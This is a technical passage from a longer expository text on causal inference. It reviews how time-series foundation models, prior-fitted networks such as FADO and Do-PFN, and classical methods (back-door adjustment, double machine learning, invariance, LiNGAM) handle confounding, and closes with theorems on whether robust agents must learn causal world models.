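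Bai gave the models three levels of access to the confounder and worked out the gap that an ordinary least-squares regression, fitted to the same record, would have at each level:

- **Hidden.** The record leaves out Z, so the regression credits X with part of Z's effect.
- **Past only.** The record includes Z, but its future is unknown. This is the usual situation in practice. The regression finds the right coefficient for X, but Bai's version then guesses the missing values of Z from the planned values of X. Raising X therefore also raises the guess for Z, as if the planner's decision were evidence about the confounder.
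- **Known future.** The model also receives Z's future path, which is the same in both forecasts. The regression's gap is zero.

### Results for the four models

With the confounder hidden, every model's gap rose in proportion to the regression's. TabPFN-TS matched the regression, and the other three had larger gaps. The table also gives the results with future values of Z supplied, which should remove the gap.

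| Method | Gap relative to regression, Z hidden | Share of gap left, Z's future known | Effect estimated from randomised records, Z's future known (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares regression | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | 89% | 0.89 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with regression layer | 1.26 | 88% | 1.32 |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 107% | 0.63 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 58% | 0.97 |

Supplying future values of the confounder Z helped Chronos-2 somewhat and the other models little or not at all. It also made TiRex-2 rely so heavily on Z that its forecast responded too weakly to X, even in randomised records.

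Bai had not anticipated a gap as large as Chronos-2's, so the model's result counts as "unclassified" under the preregistered rules. The excess probably arises because Y keeps half its value from one step to the next, so its current value reflects earlier values of Z, which also correlate with X. A regression removes this carried-over correlation if it includes Y's previous value, and otherwise attributes it to X. The gaps of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-2.5 were close to that of the regression without Y's previous value, at 0.94 to 1.17 times its size.

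The past-only results may be worse than they look. Y depends on the previous value of Z, so the first forecast step requires only the last recorded value of Z, which the models had. An ideal predictor would have no gap at that step. Bai's regression estimates Z even there, which Bai describes as a modelling choice, so it is a lenient standard. Yet including Z's past barely changed the models' average gaps, which went from 0.77 to 0.73 for Chronos-2 and stayed at 0.62 for TiRex-2.

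Bai also set β to zero, so that X had no effect. Given observational records with Z's past, Chronos-2 estimated an effect of 0.47, TiRex-2 0.48 and TimesFM-2.5 0.72, compared with 0.42 for the regression. TabPFN-TS cannot use a confounder whose future is unknown, but even with Z's future supplied it estimated 0.44, whereas the regression correctly gives 0. Given randomised records, all four models estimated effects within 0.01 of zero.

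Longer records did not remove the confounding gap. As the record grew from 128 to 2,048 steps, Chronos-2's response in randomised data rose almost to the correct size, but at 2,048 steps the gap was still 0.98 with Z hidden and 0.39 with Z's future known.

The pattern also appeared outside Bai's equations. On DoTime, a benchmark of 12,150 simulated cases with non-linear equations, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 forecast the outcome more accurately than any other method except an oracle that had the true answers. But they got the direction of an intervention's effect right only 68% and 67% of the time, compared with 77% for a regression that did not adjust for confounders.

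### Missing information and unused information

When the confounder is hidden, a model's estimate may be wrong because the data do not determine the effect. Bai separated this problem from errors made by the model by using pairs of systems that, like the two lamp machines, produce matching records of X and Y. The effect of X is 1 in one system of each pair and 0.5, 0.25 or 0 in the other.

When Z is hidden, no method can distinguish the paired systems, so the right response is to give the same estimate for both. The regression did this, and Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 came close. When Z is supplied, the records contain everything needed to identify the effect. The regression then recovered 100% of the true difference between paired systems, Chronos-2 75% and TiRex-2 34%, so the remaining error comes from the models.

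The networks also retain some of that information internally. Bai trained linear probes, simple regressions that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. A probe on Chronos-2 was 96% accurate at identifying whether X had been randomised, compared with 50% for guessing. Another probe predicted the true effect with an R² of 0.80 for randomised records and 0.71 for observational ones, where 1 would be perfect. Results for TiRex-2 were similar.

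The probes show that the first stages of the network preserve information about the effect. This is a weaker claim than Bai's conclusion that the models represent the effect but forecast from the association. Statistics computed directly from the same records predicted the true effect with an R² of 0.997, so the network may only preserve enough of the record for a probe to calculate the effect.

### A wind tunnel and a light tunnel

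Bai then tested the models on recordings from two small physical devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, whose controls other researchers had varied at random. In the wind tunnel, the control was the power of the intake fan, the possible confounder was the power of the exhaust fan, and the outcome was air pressure. In the light tunnel, the control was the current through a red LED, the possible confounder was the current through a green one, and the outcome was a light sensor's reading. Because the controls followed random paths, a regression on the whole dataset could identify the true effects. But within a window of 576 steps, two random paths often rise or fall together by chance, so each window had its own degree of confounding.

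The models' responses were too weak. In the wind tunnel, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 predicted 0.2 to 0.5 times the true effect. In the light tunnel, where Bai tested only Chronos-2, it predicted 0.6 to 0.8 times the true effect. The responses also barely changed with the amount of confounding in the window. Bai interprets this as a sign that the models made little use of the control, since a model that adjusted for the confounder would have responded by about the right amount.

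In the wind tunnel, a model that responded little to the action sometimes had a smaller error than one biased by confounding. The true effect was 16.4. When the models were not given the exhaust fan's future power, the regression's typical error was 34.8 and Chronos-2's was 11.3. When they were given it, the regression's error fell to 7.9, while Chronos-2's fell only to 10.5.

### Weak responses without confounding

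*Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (Won, 2026) tested Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS on engineering systems driven by an outside input, and its main finding was also weak responses. The input in the simulated systems was random, so confounding could not explain the errors. Chronos-2 predicted changes in the right direction, but they were only 0.33 to 0.80 times the true size.

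One of the systems was a weight on a spring. Won scored predictions so that 0 was exact and 1 was as bad as predicting no change. Chronos-2 scored 0.67, while ARX, a classical method that regresses the output on past outputs and inputs, scored 0.01. On a separate set of springs, Chronos-2 still scored 0.57 with 8,192 data points, while ARX scored 0.02 with 256.

TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS barely responded. By default, they relate the output to the input at the same moment, but a weight moves only after it is pushed. When Won also gave TimesFM-2.5 the previous 32 values of the input, its response rose to between 0.81 and 1.08 times the correct size. In Bai's simulation, X affects Y within the same step, which is probably why TimesFM-2.5 responded strongly there.

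Chronos-2 can therefore underestimate an effect in randomised data and overestimate it in confounded data. The two errors can also partly cancel, so a response of the right size does not show that a model has separated the effect from the association.

The two studies differ on whether ordinary forecasting scores indicate how well a model answers what-if questions. Across Won's models and simulated systems, ranking by forecast error closely matched ranking by what-if error (rank correlation 0.92). An unpredictable input drives these systems, so a model can forecast them well only if it gets their response to that input right. Under confounding, a model can forecast well without getting the response right, as the DoTime results show.

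### Retraining on interventions

Both authors improved Chronos-2 by training it further on 3,000 simulated series. Won's extra training took 26 minutes and used systems with varied inputs. It raised the predicted responses to between 0.83 and 0.96 times their true size and cut the error on the spring from 0.67 to 0.17. The gains carried over only partly to measurements from real equipment, where classical methods remained clearly better on three of the four systems. On Silverbox, a standard test circuit, the forecast error rose from 0.54 to 0.63, while ARX's error was 0.08. The retrained model also got worse at ordinary forecasting. Its median error on hourly series rose from 0.69 to 0.89.

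Bai retrained the model on series in which X was randomised. In such data, a higher X carries no information about Z, so treating it as a sign of Z no longer improves the forecasts. Five to eight minutes of training on a laptop reduced the confounding gap by 78% when only Z's past was known and by 82% when its future was known too. Fixes that didn't involve retraining worked much less well. For example, adding eight series from randomised experiments to the model's input reduced the gap by 22% when only Z's past was known, but increased it by 20% when its future was known too.

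Forecasting again got worse. The average error on 200 hourly series rose by 47%, although the median rose by only 10%. Bai had aimed to shrink the gap by at least 50% while raising forecast error by at most 5%. Mixing in artificial series like those in Chronos-2's original training data kept the average rise to 10%. Bai met the target by also using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Over three training runs, this version reduced the gap by 52% and 61%, while forecast errors rose by 1.4% on average and 2.9% at the median. Bai developed it after ten earlier variants had failed, partly because a programming error had at first hidden how much they worsened forecasts.

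Meeting the target did not make the model's estimates causal. On the strongly confounded series with Z's past known, the estimate from observational records fell from 1.72 to 1.46, and the estimate from randomised records rose from 0.75 to 1.01. Half of the reduction in the gap between them therefore came from correcting the weak response. The observational estimate of 1.46 is still about what the confounded regression gives. Where X had no effect, the retrained model's estimate was still 0.41, and full retraining, which takes more compute, lowered it to 0.25.

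In the wind tunnel, the cheaper version's responses were still 0.42 to 0.56 times the true effect, while in the light tunnel they were now too large, at 1.15 to 1.52 times. On the matched pairs with Z supplied, it recovered 61% of the true difference, down from 75% before retraining. The retrained model seems to have learned a better default for series like those in its training, but not how to adjust reliably.

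### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A good predictor can lack the right mechanism for reasons other than confounding. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will go, but Newton's law of gravitation also gives the force on it, and so what would happen if a mass or distance changed. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits had also learned the force law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

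They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, reasoning that a network already relying on Newtonian mechanics should learn this from few examples. The network predicted the forces poorly. When they searched for formulas that matched its outputs, they found a different, meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems. One law contained only the mass of a single body and no distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

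In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to how the data was presented to the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. In a simplified version of the task, Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the network received. With only two positions, a probe could read the force from the network's activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). With 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, while the shape of the ellipse became almost perfectly readable.

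The networks with longer histories also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the most accurate network would therefore have meant choosing a Keplerian model over a Newtonian one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found a similar result in simulated control tasks, where some agents earned high rewards although their internal models predicted the consequences of actions badly.

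Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) question the test itself in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear probe before any further training. The probe's estimates of the force correlated with the true values at 0.91, even for solar systems unlike those in the training data. After the whole network was trained on forces, its outputs correlated with the true values at 0.05. They argue that the extra training erased what it was supposed to measure, partly because every example had a star of the same mass. This explanation fits the tests on our own solar system better than it fits the strange force laws, which Vafa and colleagues obtained after further training on 10,000 solar systems.

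As with the layer whose activity predicts refusal, the probe does not show whether the network used the force to calculate orbits. Vafa and colleagues tested how the network could use its knowledge on a new task, so being able to read the force from the network does not by itself contradict their result.

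## When observational data can support a causal claim

Observational data can support a causal claim when assumptions supply the information that the data lack. In Bai's tests, an ordinary regression recovered the true effect from purely observational records when the records included the confounder. The main methods need different assumptions and fail in different ways when those assumptions are false.

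### Back-door adjustment

Back-door adjustment needs a record of X, Y and a set of variables Z that blocks every confounding path between them. Pearl's formula, from 1993, is

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | X = x, Z = z] × P(Z = z)

where the sum runs over the values z. The analyst finds the average outcome at X = x for each value of Z, then averages these results according to how common each value of Z is in the whole dataset.

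In the first lamp model, the average reading at brightness x and voltage z is x + z. The voltage averages zero over the whole log, so the formula gives x, the correct effect of 1 per unit of brightness. The misleading slope of 1.5 comes from averaging x + z over only the voltages logged at brightness x, which average x/2.

The back-door criterion specifies which sets of variables are valid to adjust for. The set must contain nothing that X affects, and it must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. A set blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain or fork on that path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither the collider nor anything downstream of it.

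One variable can be both a confounder and a collider. Suppose the time of day affects both the voltage and the lamp, and nearby machinery affects both the voltage and the sensor. The voltage is still a confounder, so the set must include it. But holding the voltage constant makes the time of day and the machinery correlate, which opens a new path from lamp to sensor, so the set must also include the time of day or the machinery.

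Adjusting for the voltage also requires records with the same voltage but different brightnesses. If the voltage determined the brightness exactly, there would be no such records.

### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one input. For each value x of that input, the software sets the input to x in every row of the data, leaves the other inputs unchanged, and averages the outputs. This average is the marginal value function from SHAP with one known input.

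Zhao and Hastie (2019) point out in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that this calculation is the back-door formula, with the model's output in place of the true average outcome and all the other inputs as the adjustment set. If the model is accurate and the other inputs satisfy the back-door criterion, the plot shows the causal effect, whatever the type of model. The plot for brightness has a slope of 1 if the model is trained on brightness and voltage, but 1.5 if it is trained on brightness alone, and neither plot shows whether its slope is the causal effect.

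The criterion is hard to meet here because the adjustment set includes every other input, even those that X affects. Suppose the model also receives the light level measured at the sensor, and the lamp affects the reading only through that light level. An accurate model would then not use the lamp's brightness, and the plot would be flat even though turning up the lamp raises the reading.

Zhao and Hastie tried the method on housing data from 506 areas around Boston, which economists had collected to estimate how much people would pay for clean air. They assumed that air pollution affects none of the other recorded variables, such as crime and the distance to the city centre, and that these variables block every back-door path. Plots from three kinds of model suggested that prices barely respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices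 drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from remaining confounding. Agreement among the models could not settle this, because all three adjusted for the same variables.

Often the record contains only a rough measurement of a confounder. Suppose the lamp's log has a voltmeter reading W, which equals the voltage plus independent noise of variance 1. Regressing Y on X and W gives X a coefficient of 4/3, so adjusting for W removes only a third of the bias. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald, 2026) shows that the effect can still be identified if the analyst knows how the measurement error arises. An engineer who knows the voltmeter's noise variance can subtract it from the variance of W and redo the calculation, which gives X a coefficient of 1.

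The theorem also covers non-linear relationships. It requires the measurement to be a one-to-one function of the confounder plus independent noise, and most familiar noise distributions qualify. It doesn't apply to a meter that records the square of the voltage, because squaring loses the sign.

### When the confounder is missing

Other variables can sometimes make up for an unmeasured confounder. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for several such cases, two of which are easy to illustrate with the lamp.

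An instrument is a variable that changes X, affects Y only through X, and shares no cause with Y. Suppose the log omits the voltage but records u, the lamp's own random flicker. The covariances of u with the reading and with the brightness are both 1, so their ratio is 1, the true effect. In the rival machine, where the lamp has no effect, the flicker is unrelated to the reading and the ratio is 0. With the instrument, we can tell apart two machines that we could not tell apart from the original log. The instrument would fail if the flicker also disturbed the sensor's electronics, and we may not be able to detect that from the data alone.

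Front-door adjustment uses a variable that carries the whole effect of X on Y, such as the light level at the sensor. The analyst estimates the lamp's effect on the light level, then the light level's effect on the reading while adjusting for the lamp's brightness. In a linear system, multiplying the two estimates gives the lamp's effect on the reading. The voltage can be unmeasured, but it must not affect the light level except through the lamp.

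### Double machine learning

When dozens of confounders act in complicated ways, back-door adjustment needs a flexible learner, whose errors can distort the estimated effect. Double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues introduced in 2018, limits this distortion. One model predicts X from the confounders, and another predicts Y from the confounders alone. The analyst subtracts each prediction from the actual value and regresses the leftover part of Y on the leftover part of X. If the effect is the same size for everyone, the slope estimates it.

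In the lamp example, the best prediction of the brightness from the voltage is Z, which leaves a residual of u. The best prediction of the reading from the voltage is 2Z, which leaves a residual of u + e. Regressing the second residual on the first gives a slope of 1.

Now suppose both models are somewhat wrong. The brightness model predicts (1 − a)Z and the reading model predicts (2 − b)Z, so some of the voltage remains in both leftovers. The slope becomes

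(1 + ab) / (1 + a²)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, this is about 1.01. If an engineer instead subtracted the voltage's direct effect from the reading, with an error of 0.2 in that effect, and regressed the result on the brightness, the estimate would be 1.1. The double method has a smaller error because a and b affect its estimate only through products, and the product of two small errors is much smaller than either. If each model's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) as the number of records n grows, the resulting bias shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the usual rate for sampling error. Analysts normally fit the models on one part of the data and calculate the leftovers on another. Otherwise a model that overfits its training data would also remove part of u.

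None of this corrects for a hidden confounder. If the log lacks the voltage, the models have nothing to predict from, so the leftovers are X and Y themselves and the slope is 1.5. If the log has only the noisy voltmeter's readings, even perfect predictions give a slope of 4/3. Dillon and colleagues' false estimate for discounts also came from double machine learning, which could not adjust for customers' unrecorded need for the product.

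Estimates can be poor even without hidden confounding. *CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on benchmarks where adjusting for the recorded variables is sufficient. On one benchmark, a version of double machine learning based on decision trees had an average error of 8% of the true effect. On two others, built from a job-training study, its average errors were 103% and 105%, slightly worse than always estimating zero.

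### Invariance across environments

Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2016, uses data from several environments, such as different factories. It assumes that the mechanism producing the outcome Y is the same in every environment while other things change. For each subset of the features, the method tests whether the subset's relationship to Y is the same across environments. It reports a feature as a cause only if that feature appears in every subset that passes.

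Suppose a second factory has the same kind of lamp and sensor but a less stable supply, so its voltage has variance 4 instead of 1. The slope of the reading on the brightness is 1.5 in the first factory and 1.8 in the second, so brightness alone fails the test. Brightness and voltage together pass, each with a coefficient of 1 in both factories. But voltage alone also passes, with a slope of 2 in both, so the method reports only voltage as a cause. In a third factory, where the lamps respond half as strongly to the voltage, that slope is 1.5. When this factory is included, voltage alone fails, and the method reports both causes.

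The method is conservative by design, so it often misses causes. If the voltage is hidden, brightness alone fails the test and the method identifies no causes. The same happens if someone recalibrates the sensor in one factory, because even the true causes then have a different relationship to the reading there.

A subset of features can pass the test even if some of them are not causes. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. One symptom looks different in people with a different skin tone. If the other symptom looks the same, a subset containing it and the two causes can pass. That symptom is useful for diagnosis, but changing it would not prevent cancer.

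In 2024, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt used real tabular data to test the idea that invariance also improves predictions, because a model that uses only causes should keep working when circumstances change. Models restricted to causal features did not generalise better to new settings than models that used all the features.

Kostin and colleagues also note that invariance methods often perform worse than ordinary training on realistic benchmarks, for two reasons. The available environments usually don't reveal which features are invariant, and the invariant features may predict weakly on their own. A doctor who ignored every symptom would diagnose badly, even if her error rate were the same in every hospital. In theory, invariance protects against the worst shifts, but many real shifts are mild. The poor results are therefore evidence against using invariance to improve everyday prediction,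 but they provide little evidence about whether it can identify causes.

Kostin and colleagues also work out when causal knowledge does improve prediction in linear models, given some labelled records from the new setting. Reliably choosing between two candidate models whose errors in that setting differ by Δ requires on the order of 1/Δ records, whichever algorithm is used. Large shifts tend to make Δ large, so causal knowledge helps most when the new setting is very different.

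### Asymmetries in the noise

A single observational dataset is sometimes enough to tell which of two variables is the cause. For example, suppose we toss two coins and score each +1 or −1. Let X be the first coin's score, e the second coin's score, and Y = X + e their sum.

Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1 and a residual e that is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever X is. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of 1/2 and a residual of X − Y/2. This residual is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and +1 or −1 when Y is 0. It is uncorrelated with Y, as in any regression, but its size depends on Y. A linear equation in which Y causes X, with independent noise, could not produce this pattern.

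If X and e are Gaussian, the asymmetry disappears. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the residual is independent of the predictor whichever variable is the predictor. This is why the lamp's log also fitted a model in which the sensor drives the lamp.

In 2006, Shohei Shimizu and colleagues used this asymmetry to build a method called LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model). From observational data, it finds an order of the variables in which each variable's residual is independent of the variables before it, and then estimates the effects. It assumes linear equations, non-Gaussian noise, no feedback loops and no hidden common causes. Many non-linear systems with additive noise have a similar asymmetry.

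Non-Gaussian data can also reveal a hidden confounder. Suppose Z, u and e in the lamp example are coin tosses and the log omits Z. Regressing the reading on the brightness leaves a residual of ±1 when the brightness is 2 or −2, but of −2, 0 or 2 when the brightness is 0. Regressing the brightness on the reading also leaves a residual that depends on the regressor. Neither direction fits, so an analyst who trusts the linear form can tell that something is missing from the model.

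### Networks trained on simulated causal models

A prior-fitted network is a transformer that takes a whole table of data as input and answers a question about it in one pass. Researchers train it on simulated tables with known answers. For causal questions, they draw a structural causal model at random, use it to generate an observational table, and calculate what an intervention in the same model would do. The network receives only the table and learns to predict the result of the intervention. The distribution they draw the models from is the prior, which replaces the assumptions an analyst would otherwise state.

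CausalPFN's prior contains no hidden confounders. To build it, Balazadeh and colleagues take a table, relabel two of its columns as the average outcomes with and without a treatment, and assign the treatment at random with a probability that depends only on the recorded variables. They prove that the ideal predictor for a prior converges to the true effects as the table grows if and only if the prior is identifiable, meaning that observational data determine the effects in almost every system the prior contains. Across 310 benchmark tasks, CausalPFN had the best average rank among 12 methods at estimating how effects vary between cases.

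CausalPFN can also be overconfident. When Balazadeh and colleagues tested a version on a family of equations it was not trained on, its uncertainty intervals were much too narrow. A correction based on the observed outcomes solved this in their tests. But such a correction cannot reliably reveal a hidden confounder, since it uses only observational data.

*Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on a broader prior that includes systems with hidden confounders. The network predicts the whole distribution of outcomes under an intervention on a yes-or-no treatment. In simulations, it was about as accurate as methods that received the true causal graph. Robertson and colleagues trained another network on the same prior to predict observational outcomes, and it was significantly worse at predicting outcomes under intervention. This suggests that training on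 interventions made an important difference.

One of their six test cases had a hidden confounder that made the effect unidentifiable. Do-PFN's predictions there were suitably uncertain but more accurate than those of the other methods. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the data still ruled out some effects, much as the residuals do in the coin version of the lamp.

### FADO

CausalPFN and Do-PFN estimate the effect of one treatment that the user chooses. FADO, which Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) introduced in *FADO*, estimates the effect of every feature in a table at once, as a causal alternative to SHAP scores. Its target for feature i is

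τᵢ = ( E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)] ) / σ

where the features are in standard deviations from their averages and σ is the standard deviation of Y. This is a total effect, so it includes effects that pass through other features. In the first lamp model, moving the brightness from one standard deviation below average to one above raises the reading by 2√2. Dividing by √6 gives τ = 1.15. In the rival model, τ is 0.

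Flaxman and colleagues trained the network for 150,000 steps on simulated tables with 3 to 15 features. The tables came from 11 families of causal models, including linear, polynomial and neural-network equations, some with hidden confounders. Training minimised the squared difference between the predicted and true values of τ and took about 15 hours on one graphics processor.

They then tested FADO on 200 new systems from each family, with five features and 512 rows per table. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects in linear systems and 0.74 in linear systems with a hidden confounder. Using the plain correlation between each feature and the outcome scored 0.62 and 0.60. A separate test, on 500 systems of each kind, compared FADO with other methods:

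| Method | Linear, Gaussian noise | Linear, non-Gaussian noise | Polynomial | Hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FADO | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| LiNGAM | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Plain correlation | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Double machine learning | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

LiNGAM was almost perfect when its assumptions held, but worse than plain correlation when the noise was Gaussian. Double machine learning did badly, partly because Flaxman and colleagues applied it to each feature in turn and treated all the other features as confounders. Some of these were effects of the feature being tested or of the outcome, so the adjustment sets violated the back-door criterion.

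### Falling back on the prior

FADO does worse with Gaussian noise and hidden confounders because the table often doesn't determine the effect. Suppose its prior contained only the two Gaussian lamp machines, in equal numbers and with the voltage hidden. It would be impossible to identify the machine from a table, however many rows it had. The answer with the smallest average squared error would be 0.58, halfway between the true effects of 1.15 and 0 and wrong for both machines. If 90% of the simulated machines had the effect of 1.15, the best answer would be 1.04.

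Flaxman and colleagues prove more generally that, under some regularity conditions, the ideal predictor converges to the true effect as the table grows if that effect is identifiable within the prior. If the effect isn't identifiable, the predictor converges to the average effect across all the systems that match the data, weighted by how common they are in the prior. They also prove that for two systems that match the same data, no method that uses only the table can guarantee an expected squared error below a quarter of the squared difference between their effects. For the lamp machines, this lower bound is 1/3.

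This also explains how FADO can score 0.79 on Gaussian systems, where the direction of an effect is generally not identifiable. The test systems came from the same families as the training systems, so guesses based on what is common in the prior were often good. Someone studying a real machine doesn't know whether it resembles the prior. The uncertainty intervals Flaxman and colleagues calculated by resampling a table's rows don't solve this problem. Intervals meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time did so 82% of the time in identifiable linear systems, but only 39% in unidentifiable ones. Resampling measures the error from having too few rows, but the unidentifiable systems would remain ambiguous with any number of rows.

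Results on real data were mixed. Across 124 randomised trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment effect correlated at 0.85 with the trials' own results, compared with 0.96 for CausalPFN's. The treatments were randomised, so this comparison did not test whether either network can remove confounding.

Flaxman and colleagues took data from a marketing experiment that had randomly assigned customers to receive an email, and added a column consisting of the outcome plus noise. Changing that column could not affect the outcome, yet FADO estimated its effect at 1.03, the largest in the table. It estimated the email's effect at −0.01, while the experiment's estimate was 0.22. On recordings from the light tunnel, FADO estimated the largest effect for an infrared sensor's reading, which had no effect on the outcome. Flaxman and colleagues conclude that FADO ranks features reliably but doesn't estimate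 the sizes of effects accurately, although in both of these cases the ranking was wrong too.

### Separating the assumptions from the estimate

*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes *CausalFM*, a network that only estimates the causal effect. The user decides from knowledge of the subject whether, for instance, a variable is a valid instrument.

Jung and colleagues tested how much this separation matters. They simulated 40 systems and produced several records of each, each containing the confounder, a variable carrying the whole effect, an instrument, or noisy measurements of the confounder. The true effects were the same across each system's records. TabPFN, a prior-fitted network for ordinary prediction, had the lowest error on three of the four kinds of record when combined with the appropriate causal procedure. CausalFM did best on the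 records with an instrument. CausalPFN and Do-PFN were at a disadvantage because they received most of the extra variables as ordinary columns, with no indication of their roles.

Jung and colleagues also changed the systems and checked whether the estimates responded correctly. When they reversed the confounder's influence on the outcome, the true effect stayed the same, but CausalPFN's estimates changed considerably. When they doubled the true effect, Do-PFN's estimates followed the change poorly. TabPFN with an explicit procedure generally did better on both tests.

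If the data and assumptions don't identify an effect, an analyst can sometimes calculate a range for it. Suppose half the patients in a record took a drug and 60% of them recovered, which is 30% of all patients. The record doesn't show how many of the other half would have recovered with the drug, but it could be anywhere from none to all of them. If everyone had taken the drug, the recovery rate would therefore have been between 30% and 80%, whatever confounders are missing from the record.

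## Whether successful agents must learn causes

Networks such as Do-PFN and FADO can estimate causal effects because researchers trained them on simulations with known answers. A different argument is that some systems must have learned about causes, whatever their training, because they could not otherwise perform so well. This argument concerns learned decision-makers, which are trained systems that output actions or decisions, such as robot policies and language-model agents. A policy is the rule such a system uses to turn observations into decisions.

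### Good decisions in a changed environment

The strongest result of this kind is a theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). The theorem concerns an environment whose variables affect one another according to a causal graph. An agent observes some of these variables and makes one decision. Its utility, or score, depends on both the decision and the environment. The agent's regret is the best achievable average utility minus the agent's own average utility.

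Someone then changes the environment and tells the agent what changed. Each change is a local intervention or a mixture of them. A local intervention alters a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a value or flipping it from on to off. A mixture applies one intervention with some probability and another otherwise.

Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions on every variable, its decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the utility. If the regret is small but not zero, the decisions determine an approximate model. This model may lack weak arrows, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to make low-regret decisions. Like the causal hierarchy theorem, this result holds for almost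 every environment.

Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To judge their risks without retraining, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

### Reading a causal model off an agent's bets

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model. In a simpler lamp example, the lamp is either on or off, and a sensor reads either high or low. An agent bets on the reading and earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. When someone switches the lamp on, the reading is high with probability 0.8. An observer who sees only the agent's bets can work out that probability.

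The agent bets on a high reading if the observer says that someone has switched the lamp on, and on a low reading if the observer says that someone has forced the reading low. The observer then tells the agent that the first happened with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. If switching the lamp on gives a high reading with probability 0.8, the overall probability of a high reading is 0.8q, so the best bet changes from low to high when 0.8q = 1/2, at q = 0.625. The observer varies q to find where the bet changes, then recovers the lamp's probability as 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. The observer does the same for a lamp that someone has switched off, and the difference between the two probabilities is the lamp's effect.

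An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 could change its bet anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69. The observer's estimate would then fall between 0.73 and 0.89.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes an agent that copes with interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables it can't observe. Few real agents face such a test. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to still have some causal knowledge, but less than the full model. They also exclude changes that are not interventions, such as a new rule for selecting which cases the agent sees.

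A more serious restriction is that the decision must not affect the environment variables that influence the utility. Image classification meets this condition, but most robotics and control tasks do not, because each action changes the situation the agent faces next. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such tasks, since the condition mainly simplifies the proofs.

Here, "learned a causal model" means only that the agent's decisions across all the changed environments contain enough information to reconstruct the model. The agent might still have no separate representation of the model and never use one to reason.

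The theorem also doesn't show where an agent gets the causal information. The two lamp machines produced identical recorded data, so an agent trained only on such data could not make the best prediction for both machines after someone set the brightness. If the training data and the built-in assumptions don't identify the causal model, no training method can produce an agent as robust as the theorem requires.

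### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop this restriction and allow actions that affect the environment. Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. In each state, an action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. The agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for that goal.

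They proved that the agent's policy then determines the probability P of every transition from one state to another, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method again relies on finding the point where the agent changes its choice. Suppose a robot presses an unreliable switch that works 30% of the time. It must press the switch 100 times and choose whether to aim for at most r successes or more than r. A good robot aims for more than r when r is small and at most r when r is large. Its choice changes at about r = 30, which reveals the probability of 0.3.

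Longer goals compensate for poor performance when estimating the switch's probability. If the agent achieves goals only half as often as an optimal agent would, goals of 101 steps are enough to determine the probability to within about 0.09, and goals of 10,001 steps to within about 0.009. But an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need such a model, even if it is optimal, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

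Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in simulated environments with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

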